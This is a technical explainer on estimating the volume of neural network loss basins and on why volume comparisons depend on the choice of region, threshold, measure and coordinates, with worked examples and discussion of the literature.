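# Estimating the volume of neural network basins, and when volume comparisons fail

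## What the volume of a basin is and why it is measured

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers, its weights and biases (from here on, "weights" covers both). For a fixed architecture, each possible setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. The number of dimensions, n, ranges from a few dozen in toy examples to billions in language models. Training moves the network from a random starting point to one where it does its task well. Around that point there is usually a region where the network does the task about equally well, and people loosely call this region the network's basin.

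The volume of a basin is the amount of parameter space it fills. Researchers estimate it because it may help explain why trained networks generalize to new data, and because it measures a network's complexity. A network in a larger basin is simpler in the sense that its weights can be specified less precisely.

### Loss, minima and generalization

Training reduces the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a fixed set of training examples. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam et al., 2019) uses the standard loss for networks that sort inputs into classes, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples. The loss is zero when the network is certain and right on every example, and a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.90 on the correct class.

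Every point in parameter space has a loss, so we can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with hills and valleys. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to look for a minimum. It computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, takes a short step downhill, and repeats.

At a minimum the slope is zero, so the shape of the valley depends on how fast the slope changes as one moves away. The Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this change. Its eigenvectors give n perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature along one of them, so a step of length d in that direction raises the loss by about ½λd². Sharp minima have larger curvatures than flat ones, and a direction is called flat if the loss barely changes along it.

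A network with low training loss can still do poorly on new data. Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right on new examples from the same source. A network with high test accuracy is said to generalize. Huang and colleagues compared a ResNet-18, a common image network, with a linear model on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The ResNet had 269,722 weights and the linear model had 298,369. Both reached perfect training accuracy, but the ResNet got 92% of test images right and the linear model only 49%.

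Neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still generalize badly. The same researchers showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a further set of examples, which they call poisoning. On photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), a normally trained ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one reached 28.2%, although both started from the same weights and fitted the training set perfectly. So parameter space contains bad minima as well as good ones, and ordinary training somehow ends up at the good ones.

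### How volume behaves in many dimensions

To speak of the size of a region one needs a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to regions. The familiar one, Lebesgue measure, extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. Under it, the ball of radius r in n dimensions (all points within distance r of a center) has volume

V = ωₙ · rⁿ, with ωₙ = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1).

Here ωₙ is the volume of the ball of radius 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For n = 1, 2 and 3 the formula gives 2r, πr² and (4/3)πr³. The factor ωₙ peaks at about 5.26 in five dimensions and then shrinks toward zero. In a million dimensions it is about 10^(−2,383,766).

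That tiny factor cancels when one compares two balls in the same space, because both volumes contain it. The ratio of the volumes is then the ratio of the radii to the power n. In the plane, increasing the radius by 1% increases the area by about 2%. In a space of a million dimensions, the same increase multiplies the volume by 1.01^1,000,000. The base-10 logarithm of 1.01 is about 0.00432137, and a million times that is about 4321, so the larger ball has about 10^4321 times the volume of the smaller.

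Ordinary computer arithmetic only handles numbers up to about 10^308, so it cannot hold this ratio. Researchers therefore work with log-volumes. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, log V = log ωₙ + n log r, in which every term has a manageable size. In a million dimensions, a 1% error in a ball's radius changes its volume by about 4321 orders of magnitude. That is small compared with the 2.4 million orders of magnitude in log ωₙ, but very large if the two networks being compared differ by only a few thousand.

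Basins are not balls, since some directions are much flatter than others. The next simplest shape is an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by a different amount along each of n perpendicular axes. Its volume is that of the unit ball times the product of its half-axes:

V = ωₙ · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ.

If the loss near a minimum follows the ½λd² rule exactly, it has risen by an amount c once d reaches √(2c/λ). The region where the loss has risen by less than c is then an ellipsoid with half-axes aᵢ = √(2c/λᵢ). With two weights, curvatures of 100 and 1, and c = 0.1, the half-axes are about 0.045 and 0.447, and the area is about 0.063. If a curvature is zero, its half-axis is infinite, and so is the volume. This is a problem for real networks.

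*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. This holds if "twice as flat" means twice as wide. If it means half the curvature, each half-axis grows only by a factor of √2, and the volume grows by a factor of 2^(N/2). Both factors are enormous for any network in use, but their logarithms differ by a factor of two.

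### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is one proposed explanation, based on the loss landscape, for why training finds minima that generalize well. It holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more volume than those that do not, and that training finds them mainly for this reason. Another family of explanations is based on the training method, and holds that SGD has some built-in preference for solutions that generalize.

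Huang and colleagues argued in 2019 that minima that generalize well lie in wide basins and bad ones in narrow basins, and that a search with some randomness hits a region in proportion to its volume, not its width. They had trained one image network with 13 different methods, two of which used no gradients, and every resulting network generalized far better than their linear model. This suggested that the explanation was the shape of the loss rather than any one optimizer. The widths do not look dramatically different in pictures of the landscape, but they estimated that on SVHN the basins of good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of bad ones. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of their CIFAR-10 model, good basins would need to be only about 9% wider than bad ones to produce a gap of that size, if the difference is the same in every direction.

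Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They wanted a training method in which volume could be the only bias, and settled on "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random and redraws them until the network classifies the whole training set correctly. The slides for their talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe a LeNet (a small image network) with more than 10,000 weights, 2 to 32 training examples in two classes, and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With this method, the chance of ending in a given part of the low-loss region equals that part's share of the region's volume, so the hypothesis becomes a testable statement about volumes.

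Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a random network were right on each of 32 two-class examples with probability one half, independently, finding one that was right on all 32 would take about four billion draws on average, and each further example would double that number. Real networks give correlated answers, so the actual number can be lower, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, still judge the method infeasible for larger training sets or for many classes. Finding out whether volume matters for a network of ordinary size therefore requires another way to estimate volumes.

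Which volume to estimate depends on the version of the hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish two. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at a point depends only on its loss and its probability under a prior related to how the network's starting weights are drawn. They think this is probably false for real training. In their weaker "basin" version, training may favor some points within a basin over others, but the chance of ending in a given basin still follows its size. Pakman and colleagues instead consider the total volume of all parameter settings that fit the training data and also generalize. Measuring one basin cannot settle a question about that total because, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out, many small basins can add up to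 a large volume.

Pakman and colleagues also object, more basically, that volume is either tautological or ill-defined as a foundational explanation of generalization. Whether a network generalizes depends on the test data as well as the training set, so "generalizing solutions fill more volume" is not a fact about the network and its training data alone. They would rather start from simplicity bias, the finding by Pérez and colleagues in 2019 and others after them that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. On that view, the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias and holds where the task itself is simple. This seems logically right, and the measurements are no less interesting for it, since simplicity bias is also about how much volume a function has.

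Tests of the hypothesis have given conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails in one simplified model, matrix factorization, when the network is wide compared with its depth.

### Volume as description length

The link between volume and simplicity is older than the hypothesis. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant, and argued that such a region takes few bits to describe. The argument considers one weight at a time. If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and the network tolerates an error of ⅛ either way, we can describe the weight by repeatedly halving the interval, writing down one bit each time for the half that contains the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the tolerance. This takes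 about three bits, compared with about ten for a tolerance of 1/1024.

The total number of bits over all the weights is log₂ of the ratio of the volume of the whole cube of allowed values to the volume of the box of tolerable ones. Doubling the box's volume reduces the total by one bit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method on this that lowers the error and enlarges the box at the same time.

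Bits matter because of the minimum description length principle, by which the best model of some data is the one that minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the description of its errors. Hinton and van Camp applied this principle to networks in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, using what they call the "bits back" argument. A sender wants to transmit a network to a receiver, and any network from some distribution Q will do. The sender uses random bits to pick one precise network from Q and encodes it using a prior distribution P that both sides know. This encoding is long, because precise weights have many digits. But the receiver can rerun the training method to reconstruct Q, and then work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have reached the receiver as an extra message, so their number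 is subtracted from the length of the encoding. The net length is the average over Q of log(Q/P), which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions.

Now let Q be uniform over a basin A and P uniform over a larger region S of possible starting weights. Their densities are 1/vol(A) and 1/vol(S), so the net number of bits is log vol(S) − log vol(A). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from P lands in the basin. Scherlis and Belrose do this calculation and also treat a Gaussian prior. With that prior, the number of bits has a further term that grows with the basin's distance from the origin, so if two basins have equal volume, the one farther from the origin takes more bits.

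The same quantity determines how many training examples guess and check needs. If a random draw succeeds with probability p, the procedure takes 1/p draws on average, and Pakman and colleagues explain that one can treat it as a choice among roughly 1/p candidate functions. By standard learning theory, the number of training examples it needs is then proportional to log(1/p).

For real networks these probabilities are extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a draw from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, has a 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store a weight. The figure per weight could be this high partly because training moved the weights far into the tails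 of the starting distribution, or partly because the volume was underestimated. Estimates of this kind often give only a lower bound on the volume.

### What an estimator has to decide

Measuring a basin's volume requires first deciding which region counts as the basin. Huang and colleagues used the points near the minimum with a loss below 0.1. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use a stricter criterion, which requires the network's outputs to stay close to those of the trained network from which they measure.

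Defining the volume also requires choosing a measure. Ordinary volume is the obvious choice, but a region's ordinary volume can be infinite. Measuring the region with the distribution of starting weights always gives a finite value, though with a slightly different meaning, since it is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall in the region.

Symmetries complicate both choices. In many networks, one can double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it, or swap two neurons, without changing what the network computes. Huang and colleagues ended their paper by asking how to define volume correctly in such a space. Estimating volume requires some definition, even if it is only a convention.

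The next step is to choose an estimation method. One can compute the curvatures and use the ellipsoid formula, move outward from the trained network in random directions until the loss rises too far, or run random walks through the region and record which parts they visit most. These methods differ in how much compute they need and in whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate the volume.

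Finally, a network's log-volume has to be compared with another network's, because a single value of minus several hundred million means little by itself. The comparison is meaningful only if the choices above were the same for both networks and the difference between their log-volumes is larger than the method's errors.

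## Deciding which region counts as the basin

The word "basin" has at least two meanings. It can mean all the starting points from which training ends at a given minimum, or only the networks near that minimum that do the task well. The two can differ enormously in size, even for a model with one weight, such as one with the double-well loss L(x) = (x² − 1)². This loss is zero at its two minima, x = −1 and x = 1, and has a local maximum of 1 between them, at x = 0.

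### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which a given training rule leads to that minimum. The simplest rule is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the double well, the slope is 4x(x² − 1), so a point between 0 and 1 moves right, a point beyond 1 moves left, and both end at x = 1. The basin of attraction of x = 1 is therefore the set of all positive numbers, which has infinite length.

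Basins of attraction are useful because they tile the space. Apart from boundary points such as x = 0, every starting point that converges to a minimum belongs to exactly one basin. For a starting point drawn uniformly from a bounded region, the probability of ending at a given minimum is the fraction of the region that its basin fills. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (Casiulis and Martiniani, 2024) uses this tiling to estimate how many stable arrangements a pile of grains has, by dividing the total volume by the average basin volume.

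This is the most direct definition for explaining why training ends where it does. It doesn't measure how precisely the weights must be set, since x = 3 is in the basin of x = 1 but has a loss of 64. It also takes a lot of compute, because checking whether a point belongs to the basin means running the training rule from that point to the end.

Another problem is that the basin of a single minimum can have zero volume when minima form curves or surfaces, as they do in networks with more weights than the task needs. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) studies losses such as (uv − 1)², where every point on the curve uv = 1 is a minimum. Gradient flow on this loss never changes u² − v², so it reaches (1, 1) only from points with u = v > 0. On that line the loss is the double well again. The basin of attraction of (1, 1) is thus a half-line with zero area, and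 only the basin of a whole set of minima can have positive area.

### Dependence on the optimizer and step size

Real training takes steps of finite size, which changes the basins. Suppose gradient descent on the double well uses a step size of 0.1. At x = 2 the slope is 24, so the first step goes from 2 to −0.4, and later steps lead to −1. Gradient flow from the same point ends at +1. All starting points between about 1.87 and 2.34 switch sides. The starting points from there up to √6 ≈ 2.449 form ever narrower bands that alternate between ending at +1 and ending at −1. Beyond √6, the steps grow without limit. The basin of x = 1 now has finite length and includes some negative numbers.

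Liang and Montúfar similarly prove that, for their loss, the starting points from which gradient descent reaches a minimum form a bounded region, apart from a set of zero volume. This region shrinks as the step size grows. Near its edge, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can lead to a minimum with arbitrarily large weights. When they add a penalty on large weights, the edge becomes a fractal.

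The best measurements of how much the optimizer matters come from physics. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) simulated soft disks that repel each other when they overlap. The energy of an arrangement corresponds to the loss. They followed steepest descent from 10,000 random arrangements with a very accurate equation solver, then checked how often faster methods reached the same minimum. With more than about 64 disks, or some 126 dimensions, FIRE, which uses momentum, and L-BFGS, which estimates curvature as it goes, almost always reached a different minimum. Gradient descent with a fixed step-size setting also reached different minima beyond 128 disks.

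The errors also affect volume estimates. FIRE and L-BFGS gave larger volumes than the accurate solver for the basins that Suryadevara and colleagues measured, and the gap grew with the number of disks. The researchers picked these basins by drawing random points, which favors large basins. Since the basins tile the space, the faster methods must underestimate the volumes of smaller basins.

For packings, steepest descent is the standard, and any departure from it is an error. The right standard for neural networks is less clear. Someone who wants to know where Adam (a popular optimizer that adapts the step for each weight) ends up needs Adam's basins and has no reason to prefer those of gradient flow. Suryadevara and colleagues found that the true basins of their packings are smooth and appear fractal only when computed with the faster optimizers, and they warn against assuming that basins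 in machine learning are fractal. This is compatible with Liang and Montúfar's result because that result concerns the basins of a rule with large steps.

In networks, the boundaries between basins seem to lie very close to ordinary starting points. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image networks on the same batches in the same order, after slightly perturbing one network in each pair. They counted the two as in the same basin if the loss stayed low along the straight line between them. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to put them in different basins. The same perturbation 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Training was more sensitive with Adam, and less sensitive with larger batches or a slower initial rise in the step size. Ordinary SGD uses random batches, so the same starting point can lead to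 different basins, each with some probability.

### The low-loss region and its threshold

The other meaning of "basin" uses a loss threshold c and needs no training rule. The low-loss region is the set of all points with loss below c, so one evaluation of the loss shows whether a point belongs. In the double well with c = 0.25, x² must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives the interval from 0.707 to 1.225 and its mirror image around −1. The total volume of good solutions includes both intervals. The interval around x = 1 is a connected component, meaning the part of the region that can be reached from x = 1 without leaving the region.

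| Threshold | Connected component containing x = 1 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.949 to 1.049 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.827 to 1.147 | 0.320 |
| 0.25 | 0.707 to 1.225 | 0.518 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 to 1.412 | 1.342 |
| 1.01 | −1.416 to 1.416 | 2.832 |

Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 1.01 takes it above the top of the hump, so the two wells merge and the component more than doubles in length. When the threshold is far below that height, the length grows smoothly, roughly as the square root of the threshold.

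With n weights, the smooth growth is much faster. By the ellipsoid formula, the volume grows as c^(n/2) if every direction is curved. In a network the size of Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18, raising the threshold by 19% would then multiply the volume by about the same factor that separates good from bad minima in their estimates. Scherlis and Belrose found growth close to the c^(n/2) rate when they varied the KL threshold for Pythia 31M. Raising that threshold tenfold adds roughly 15 million orders of magnitude to the volume, which they estimate at 10^(−360 million).

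The threshold has no natural value. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* calls the choice arbitrary, and uses 0.1 for most tasks but 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where the losses are typically much smaller. Its comparisons between minima were similar at other thresholds, which supports the rankings but not the absolute volumes. Very low thresholds can also make the measurement fail. When Scherlis and Belrose used a millionth of a nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the measured volume of one network collapsed because the computer's arithmetic was too coarse to find the edge of the region.

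### Low-loss paths between trained networks

The obvious definition of a basin, a connected component of the low-loss region, often puts separately trained networks in the same basin. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between networks trained from different random starts, a phenomenon called mode connectivity.

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) went beyond single paths by using simplexes, which are triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives. They fixed two trained networks as corners, then trained additional corners to keep the loss low throughout the simplex while making its volume as large as possible. With VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10, they could add ten corners, but the eleventh made the volume collapse. They concluded that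 the connected low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. All 25 networks they sampled from each simplex got more than 98% of the training images right.

Benton and colleagues joined a handful of trained networks through regions of low loss, and inferred that all networks found by standard training lie in one connected low-loss region. This goes beyond their evidence, but if it is right, the connected region around one trained network also contains the others, so its volume is not specific to any one of them.

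However, we can't infer much about a region's volume from its being connected. A connection between two networks that spans ten dimensions could still be extremely thin in the millions of others. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) presents evidence that it is. Along low-loss paths between image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the curvature rose sharply away from the two ends, even though the loss there was often lower than at the ends.

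They then placed networks partway along a path and ran SGD, moving the weights back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. Smaller batches and larger steps, both of which make SGD noisier, sped up the drift. Their explanation is that random steps in a narrow part of a valley keep running into its steep sides, which on average pushes the network toward the wider parts. They call this an entropic barrier and say it effectively splits one valley into separate regions. Their evidence covers only the paths their search methods found, and other paths might narrow less.

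Even a modest narrowing can make the volume of such a connection negligible. If the curvature in each of a million directions is 10% higher in the middle of a path than at its ends, the cross-section there is smaller by a factor of 1.1^500,000, or about 10^20,696. Nearly all the volume then lies around the ends, so it is still reasonable to speak of separate basins, provided the definition does not depend on whether a path exists.

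### The star-shaped neighborhood

Scherlis and Belrose point out that Huang and colleagues' definition of a basin is ambiguous because it does not say which points count as near the minimum. Huang and colleagues' method measures the star-shaped neighborhood, the set of points one can reach in a straight line from the trained network (the anchor) without the cost rising to the threshold.

In one dimension, the star-shaped neighborhood is the same as the connected component, so for the double well at threshold 0.25 both run from 0.707 to 1.225. In two dimensions they can differ. For the loss (uv − 1)² at the same threshold, the connected component around (1, 1) is a curved band along uv = 1, with infinite area because of a weight symmetry. The point (4, ¼) lies in this band and has zero loss. But the straight line to it from (1, 1) passes through (2.5, 0.625), where the loss is 0.32, so (4,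 ¼) is outside the star-shaped neighborhood of (1, 1). That neighborhood ends at a finite distance in every direction and has finite area.

The main advantage of this definition is that the region can be measured. The distance to the edge in each direction describes the region completely, and one finds it by moving outward until the cost function reaches the threshold. However, the definition leaves out any low-loss points that can't be reached in a straight line without crossing the threshold. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes that the result always underestimates the full low-loss region, but argues that a local volume may still be more meaningful. Test loss can vary widely across a connected region, for example in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalize. The volume of the whole region would then include both networks that generalize and networks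 that do not.

The neighborhood also depends on the anchor. Both (1, 1) and (4, ¼) fit perfectly and lie in the same component, yet each is outside the other's neighborhood. A star-shaped volume therefore measures the neighborhood of one trained network, which can be smaller than the connected component containing that network.

### Loss or KL divergence as the cost

The remaining choice is which quantity has to stay below the threshold. If it is the training loss, the neighborhood contains networks that do well on the training data. Scherlis and Belrose prefer KL neighborhoods, which use the average KL divergence of a network's outputs from the anchor's. These contain networks that behave like the anchor, whether or not the anchor's outputs are correct.

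One reason they prefer the KL divergence is that it is always zero at the anchor, while the loss usually is not. Consider two minima with losses of 0.001 and 0.09, and a threshold of 0.1. The loss can rise by 0.099 around the first but by only 0.01 around the second. Even if both had identical curvatures in a million dimensions, their volumes would differ by nearly 500,000 orders of magnitude. A KL threshold allows the same increase around both minima.

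Defining the neighborhood by KL divergence from the anchor also lets us measure networks far from any minimum, such as those partway through training. In the double well, let x² be the network's output and 1 the correct answer, and treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance ½. The KL divergence from an anchor at a is then (x² − a²)². For a = 1 this equals the loss, so the two neighborhoods coincide. At a = 1.3 the loss is 0.476, so with a threshold of 0.25 the anchor lies outside the low-loss region and has no loss neighborhood. Its KL neighborhood at the same threshold runs from 1.091 to 1.480.

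Scherlis and Belrose also expect KL neighborhoods to be more compact, because matching all of a network's outputs is stricter than keeping the loss low. An estimate that counts only points reachable in a straight line from the anchor should miss less of a compact region. Computing the divergence requires inputs but no labels. The region contains the weights that produce nearly the same function as the anchor, so its size reflects how much of the architecture's parameter space corresponds to that function.

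Defining the basin by KL divergence from the anchor loses the direct connection to the training loss, and with it the connection to most versions of the volume hypothesis. A KL neighborhood can even exclude networks with lower loss than the anchor. Suppose the anchor gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.95 on every example, and another network gives it 0.99. The second network has the lower loss, 0.010 against 0.051, but its KL divergence from the anchor is about 0.041 nats, four times the threshold of 0.01 that Scherlis and Belrose mostly use.

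They still regard KL neighborhoods as a good proxy for loss neighborhoods, because the Hessian of the KL divergence at the anchor, known as the Fisher information matrix, is closely related to the Hessian of the loss. The argument is good close to a well-fitted minimum, where curvature determines the region's shape. It is weaker farther out, which matters because most of a high-dimensional region's volume lies near its edge.

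## Choosing the measure and the coordinates

Even after we decide which points belong to a basin, its size depends on the measure we choose. Consider a network with one weight and two sets of acceptable values, the interval from 1 to 2 and the interval from 10 to 12. Their lengths are 1 and 2, so the second is larger by length. If we store the natural logarithm of the weight instead, the same sets run from 0 to 0.69 and from 2.30 to 2.48, and the first is nearly four times as long as the second. We could also measure each set by the probability that a weight drawn from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) lands in it, which is about 0.14 for the first and 10^(−23) for the second.

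All three answers are correct, and they describe the same networks with the same outputs.

### How new coordinates change a volume

A reparametrization replaces the weights θ with new coordinates ψ = φ(θ), where φ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Every network keeps its outputs and its loss. The ordinary volume of a region A becomes

vol(φ(A)) = ∫_A |det J(θ)| dθ, with Jᵢⱼ = ∂ψᵢ/∂θⱼ.

The matrix J is the Jacobian of φ, and φ multiplies the volume of a tiny box around θ by |det J|. For ψ = log θ this factor is 1/θ, so lengths near 1 stay about the same and lengths near 10 shrink tenfold. Integrating 1/θ over the two intervals gives log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 1.2 ≈ 0.18.

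A change of coordinates preserves volume comparisons if it multiplies every volume by the same factor. For example, multiplying all n weights by 3 multiplies every volume by 3ⁿ, which shifts all log-volumes equally. If the factor varies from place to place, it can reverse a comparison, and the effect compounds over dimensions. With a million weights, the cube in which every weight lies between 10 and 12 has about 10^301,030 times the ordinary volume of the cube in which every weight lies between 1 and 2. In logarithmic coordinates, the second cube is larger by a factor of about 10^580,000.

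One can do this on purpose to any minimum. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use the coordinate

η = (|θ − θ̂|² + b)ᵃ (θ − θ̂), with b ≥ 0 and a > −½,

where θ̂ is the point to stretch or squeeze. With b = 0.01 and a = −¼, a narrow well at θ̂ becomes about 3.2 times as wide, while an equally narrow well one unit away shrinks to half its width. Neither network generalizes any better or worse for it. Dinh and colleagues conclude that the link between flatness and generalization means nothing until one has specified the parametrization.

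People do train networks in unusual coordinates. Weight normalization, for example, stores a weight vector's length and direction separately. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trained a network with ordinary weights and computed its approximate log marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models that combines the fit to the data with a prior and a curvature term, which acts as a volume. The score was −212.7. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalization and naively repeated the calculation, the score was −227.1. The fit contributed −143.4 both times, so the whole difference, a factor of nearly two million in the marginal likelihood, came from the other terms. This is partly because weight normalization adds parameters without adding degrees of freedom.

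### Keeping track of the metric

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies arise because people forget that they have already chosen a metric, a matrix G(θ) at each point in parameter space that defines lengths and angles. The matching volume element is √det G(θ) dθ, and ordinary volume is the case where G is the identity matrix. If we change coordinates and transform G correctly, to J^(−T) G J^(−1), the new volume element contains a factor 1/|det J| that cancels the stretching. For the logarithmic weight, the transformed metric is e^(2ψ), so the interval from 0 to log 2 has length ∫ e^ψ dψ = 2 − 1 = 1, which is its original length.

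This works for any metric, so we cannot use invariance to choose one. *Flatness After All?* (2025) points out that much of the literature on flatness assumes the standard dot product without addressing this choice. We still need a reason to assign length 2 to the interval from 10 to 12 in the first place.

Training may supply a metric. Gradient descent depends on the coordinates because its usual form treats the metric G as the identity in whatever coordinates the program stores. If the aim is to explain where gradient descent ends up, there is some reason to treat those coordinates as special. But Adam has a different metric, since it rescales the step for each weight, and Kristiadi and colleagues found that Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's once they took the metrics into account. A measure that changes with the optimizer fits poorly with the volume hypothesis, which plays down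 the optimizer's role.

### Ordinary volume, boxes and counting

The table shows how much the choice matters for the two intervals.

| Measure | 1 to 2 | 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length | 1 | 2 |
| Length in logarithmic coordinates | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Uniform probability between −20 and 20 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Uniform probability between −5 and 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Standard Gaussian on the weight | 0.136 | 7.6 × 10^(−24) |
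| Standard Gaussian on the weight's logarithm | 0.256 | 0.0042 |
| Number of 32-bit floating-point values | 8,388,608 | 2,097,152 |

Ordinary volume needs no further choices once the coordinates are fixed, and it does not depend on how far a region is from the origin. Its main drawback is that it is often infinite. Scherlis and Belrose trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and found that several pixels were never used in the images on which they compared outputs. The weights on those pixels could take any value without changing the network's behavior on those images.

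A uniform distribution over a box, such as the one from −1 to 1 used for guess and check, makes every volume finite. Inside the box, it is ordinary volume divided by a constant. But the result can depend on the size of the box. If training pushes weights outside the box, the region around the trained network can get probability zero. Along a completely flat direction, the region extends as far as the box does, so if one network has 1,000 more such directions than another, doubling the sides of the box multiplies the ratio of their volumes by 2^1000, or about 10^301.

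If each of a network's n weights can only be −1 or +1, there are 2ⁿ possible settings of the weights, and we can count those in the region. Relabeling the settings doesn't change the count, so no Jacobian appears. We still have to decide to count every setting equally, but that is much easier to defend than a choice of coordinates.

Computers store weights with limited precision, so ordinary networks are also finite in number and could be counted too. But floating-point values lie closer together near zero, so counting them comes close to measuring length in logarithmic coordinates. There are four times as many values between 1 and 2 as between 10 and 12, and about half of all values lie between −1 and 1.

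### Volume from the Fisher information

A more principled way to remove the dependence on coordinates is to measure how much the network's outputs change. For small steps, the Fisher information matrix F(θ), which is the Hessian of the KL divergence at the anchor, measures this change and gives the volume element √det F(θ) dθ. Roughly, a region is large under this measure if it contains many distinguishable models. F automatically transforms correctly under any change of coordinates. Scaled to a total of one, the Fisher volume is Jeffreys prior. *Deep Reference Priors* (2022) explains that this prior gives a set of models the same probability under every parametrization.

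This scaling is impossible when the total is infinite, which can happen. *Fisher-Rao Geometry and Jeffreys Prior for Pareto Distribution* (2019) derives a measure with density proportional to 1/α for a distribution with two parameters, α and β. For a fixed range of β, the interval of α from 1 to 2 therefore has about 3.8 times the measure of the interval from 10 to 12. The integral over all positive α diverges.

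For neural networks, the more serious problem is redundancy. If some direction in parameter space leaves all the outputs unchanged, F has a zero eigenvalue, so its determinant and the volume element are both zero. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its output is uv. Because two weights determine one number, at every point there is a direction that doesn't change the output, and every region has a Fisher volume of zero. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes the general case, in which the parameter settings that fit exactly form continuous families and the Fisher matrix loses rank along them.

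Real networks can be almost entirely redundant by this standard. *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning* (Sun and Nielsen, 2019) shows that the rank of the matrix computed from data is at most the number of outputs times the number of examples. Scherlis and Belrose measured an image network with 3.4 million weights on 1,024 images in ten classes, so the rank was at most 10,240 and at least 99.7% of the directions had zero curvature.

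Sun and Nielsen repair the measure by adding a small constant ε to every eigenvalue of F, so the volume element becomes √det(F + εI). This is positive but depends on the coordinates again, as they acknowledge. The choice of ε also matters a great deal. Each redundant direction contributes a factor of √ε, so if one region has 1,000 more redundant directions than another, making ε ten times smaller changes the ratio of their volumes by 500 orders of magnitude. The total volume is still infinite, so they multiply the volume element by a Gaussian to make it finite. The result lies between the Jeffreys prior and an ordinary Gaussian.

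Nearly redundant parameters also cause problems. Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, found that Jeffreys prior introduces "enormous bias" in scientific models where only a few combinations of parameters matter, because the weight it gives those combinations depends on the volume of the irrelevant ones. In an example from *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021), the prior worked well with 3 parameters, but with 26 the estimate was centered 20 standard deviations away from the data.

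Even if F had full rank, Fisher volume would be the wrong measure for comparing KL neighborhoods. For a small threshold c, each neighborhood is approximately an ellipsoid with ordinary volume ωₙ(2c)^(n/2)/√det F. Fisher volume multiplies this by √det F, leaving ωₙ(2c)^(n/2), which is the same for every network. It therefore cancels the volume differences that the volume hypothesis depends on. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that natural gradient descent, which uses the Fisher matrix to choose its steps, similarly reverses part of the architecture's uneven map from parameters to functions, and so loses some of the benefit of simple functions being common.

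The same objection applies to treating all weight settings that give the same outputs as a single point, as *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) does. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) measures flatness in a similar reduced space, where symmetries such as the rescaling of ReLU layers no longer matter. This is sensible for flatness, but for the volume hypothesis, the number of settings that produce each function may be what we want to know.

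### Probabilities and the choice of prior

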